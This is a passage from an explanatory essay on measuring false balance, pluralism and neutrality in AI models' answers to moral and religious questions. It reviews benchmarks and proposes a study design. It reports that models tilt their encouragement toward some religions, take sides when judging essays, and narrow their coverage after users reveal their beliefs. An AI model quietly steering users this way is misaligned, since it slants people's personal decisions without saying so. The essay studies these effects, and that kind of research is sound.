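If the small model gives every token of a reference view a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. If the reply contains that view, the probabilities might rise to one half, which would lower the perplexity to 2. Xu and colleagues add up the perplexities for all the reference views, so a lower total is better. Of the 12 models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most recognised that the questions were debatable, but they varied considerably in how many views they covered.

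This scoring can reward false balance. One question illustrating the method is how crop circles form, and the reference views include the theory that extraterrestrial beings left them as signs. A reply that presented this theory would tend to score better than one that left it out. GPT-4 extracted the views from documents on domains such as .edu, .org and .gov. Human annotators then checked that each view was grounded in those documents and answered the question from a particular perspective, but not whether it was credible.

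*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also measures coverage, using a metric called OvertonScore. A score of 1 would mean that a model's answers represented all the relevant viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 participants chosen to represent the American population. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest. The researchers also built an automated version, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgements.

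A low score shows that viewpoints are missing, but a higher one isn't always an improvement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring validity as well. If H is the set of views that people support or consider defensible, and M is the set of views in the model's answer, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

Suppose people consider five views on euthanasia defensible, and a model presents four of them plus four that nobody defends. Its coverage is 0.8 and its validity is 0.5. Removing the four undefended views would raise its validity to 1 and leave its coverage unchanged. Both scores depend on who decides which views are defensible. Stray and colleagues argue that an answer should include only significant views, because a complete list would be overwhelmingly long.

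Coverage and validity do not measure emphasis. The newspaper articles that gave natural causes equal attention would get the same scores as those that emphasised human causes, because both groups presented the same two views. Yet Boykoff and Boykoff counted only the first group as misleadingly balanced. A measure of false balance has to record how strongly a text supports each view as well as which views it mentions.

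Wide coverage also differs from neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between OvertonScore and political neutrality. The correlation rests on few data points if it compares the eight models with each other, but it suggests that a neutral-sounding model may leave out many people's views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views once a user revealed their own belief. Tests that use only neutral questions may therefore overestimate the range of views shown to users who reveal their beliefs.

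### A framework that penalises false equivalence

Goldfarb and colleagues, who work with the AI evaluation organisation Forum AI, built a test of neutrality that does consider the strength of claims. They interviewed senior experts from fields such as journalism, law and foreign policy about how they judged models' answers, then used the interviews to make a flowchart that sorts prompts by type and applies different rules to each. A model that argues one side at the user's request still counts as neutral, but refusing the request counts as a breach of neutrality. If a question contains a false premise, the answer must correct it without overcorrecting. If a question asks what should happen, the answer must be balanced and not steer the reader.

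Under the framework, an answer isn't neutral if it presents claims with weak evidence as equal to claims with strong evidence. An answer should also appeal to "nuance" only when the issue is really complex. The vague answer about executions would probably break both rules. But the first rule is about evidence, so it wouldn't show whether an answer had given a weak moral argument too much credit.

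In validation, people and a model applied the standards fairly consistently. Two experts working independently had an agreement of 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, and an automated judge reached an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' final labels. F1 combines how many of the judge's labels are right with how many of the relevant cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. About 100 of the roughly 160 answers in the test set did not qualify as neutral, but this doesn't show how often ordinary answers fail, because the researchers deliberately included extra examples of rare categories.

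### Balanced in form, slanted in content

An answer can favour one side without openly taking it. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, looked for this in advice about changing religion. They paired 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic, in all 182 combinations of one to leave and one to join. In each prompt, a user who had always belonged to the first felt drawn to the second and asked for the model's thoughts. GPT-5.4 rated the replies of 20 models from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

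No model actively advocated a change of religion, but the tone of the replies varied. On average, models encouraged people to become Catholic, Bahá'í or Sikh and were less supportive of leaving those faiths. They did the reverse for atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. For each model, the researchers calculated

asymmetry = the average over all religions of |J − L|,

where J is the average rating when people join a religion and L is the average when they leave it. If a model's replies average 5.5 for joining a religion and 3.5 for leaving it, that religion adds a gap of 2. A model that encourages every change equally has no asymmetry, and neither does one that urges caution about every change. Grok 4.20 had the highest score. It called one user brave for listening to the feeling and told another not to rush.

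Small asymmetry scores may reflect only chance, because the formula turns every difference into a positive number. Each average comes from 13 replies, so if ratings varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, a model with no preferences would still score about 0.3. Chance can't explain the whole pattern, since the religions involved accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings, and the preferences persisted when the researchers reworded the question. The judge also agreed well with six human raters on a sample of 28 replies, though its ratings differed from theirs by an average of 0.8 points on the replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

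Israelsen and colleagues don't call the asymmetries bias. Some religions discourage converts or demand more of their members, and a good adviser might mention that. But someone who reads only one reply can't tell whether the model's caution reflects such a reason or would disappear if the two religions were swapped.

Leaving a perspective out can also slant an answer. Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, describes *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, a study that put 150 everyday personal and ethical questions to 27 models. The models mentioned religion less often than 1,125 survey participants expected, especially on grief, marriage, family conflict and addiction. People may expect a topic to come up without wanting it to, so the gap doesn't show that the answers were bad. But a reply can offer several views on forgiveness and still omit the one that matters most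 to a religious reader. According to Brown, the study had not been through formal peer review.

Giving both sides equal space can still treat them unequally. Boykoff and Boykoff note that new and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so equal time favours familiar ideas. The claim that murderers deserve to die fits in one sentence, while an argument about how courts come to convict innocent people may need a paragraph. A model that gave each side 40 words would put the second argument at a disadvantage.

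*Arbiters of Ambivalence* found that models gave balanced and varied answers when they wrote, but took definite positions when they judged other answers. As judges, for example, they promoted vegetarianism for its health and environmental benefits. A user who asked such a model about eating meat might get a balanced answer, but then get less favourable feedback on an essay defending meat than on one opposing it.

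### How often does this happen on moral questions?

No published study seems to have directly measured how often models give false balance on moral questions. The share of both-sides answers doesn't measure this, because it includes both fair and evasive answers. Readers' complaints about false balance don't measure it either, since people may object to any answer that takes the other side seriously.

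A direct study could start with 60 questions that mix facts and values, from slavery and torture to abortion and eating meat. It would ask each question in a neutral form, with a false claim from one side, and with a false claim from the other. Repeating each version ten times would give 1,800 answers per model. Human readers would then check a sample for the five features above, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They would also need to record how strongly each answer endorsed every claim, because emphasis distinguishes false balance from merely mentioning a view.

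The pattern of a model's failures would help identify their cause. A model that corrected neither side's errors and was as noncommittal about torture as about abortion would probably be avoiding controversy in general. If it corrected only one side's errors, it would be slanted despite its balanced tone. A model that corrected both sides' errors and gave a verdict on torture, but withheld one on abortion and explained the disagreement, would have a good claim to principled neutrality.
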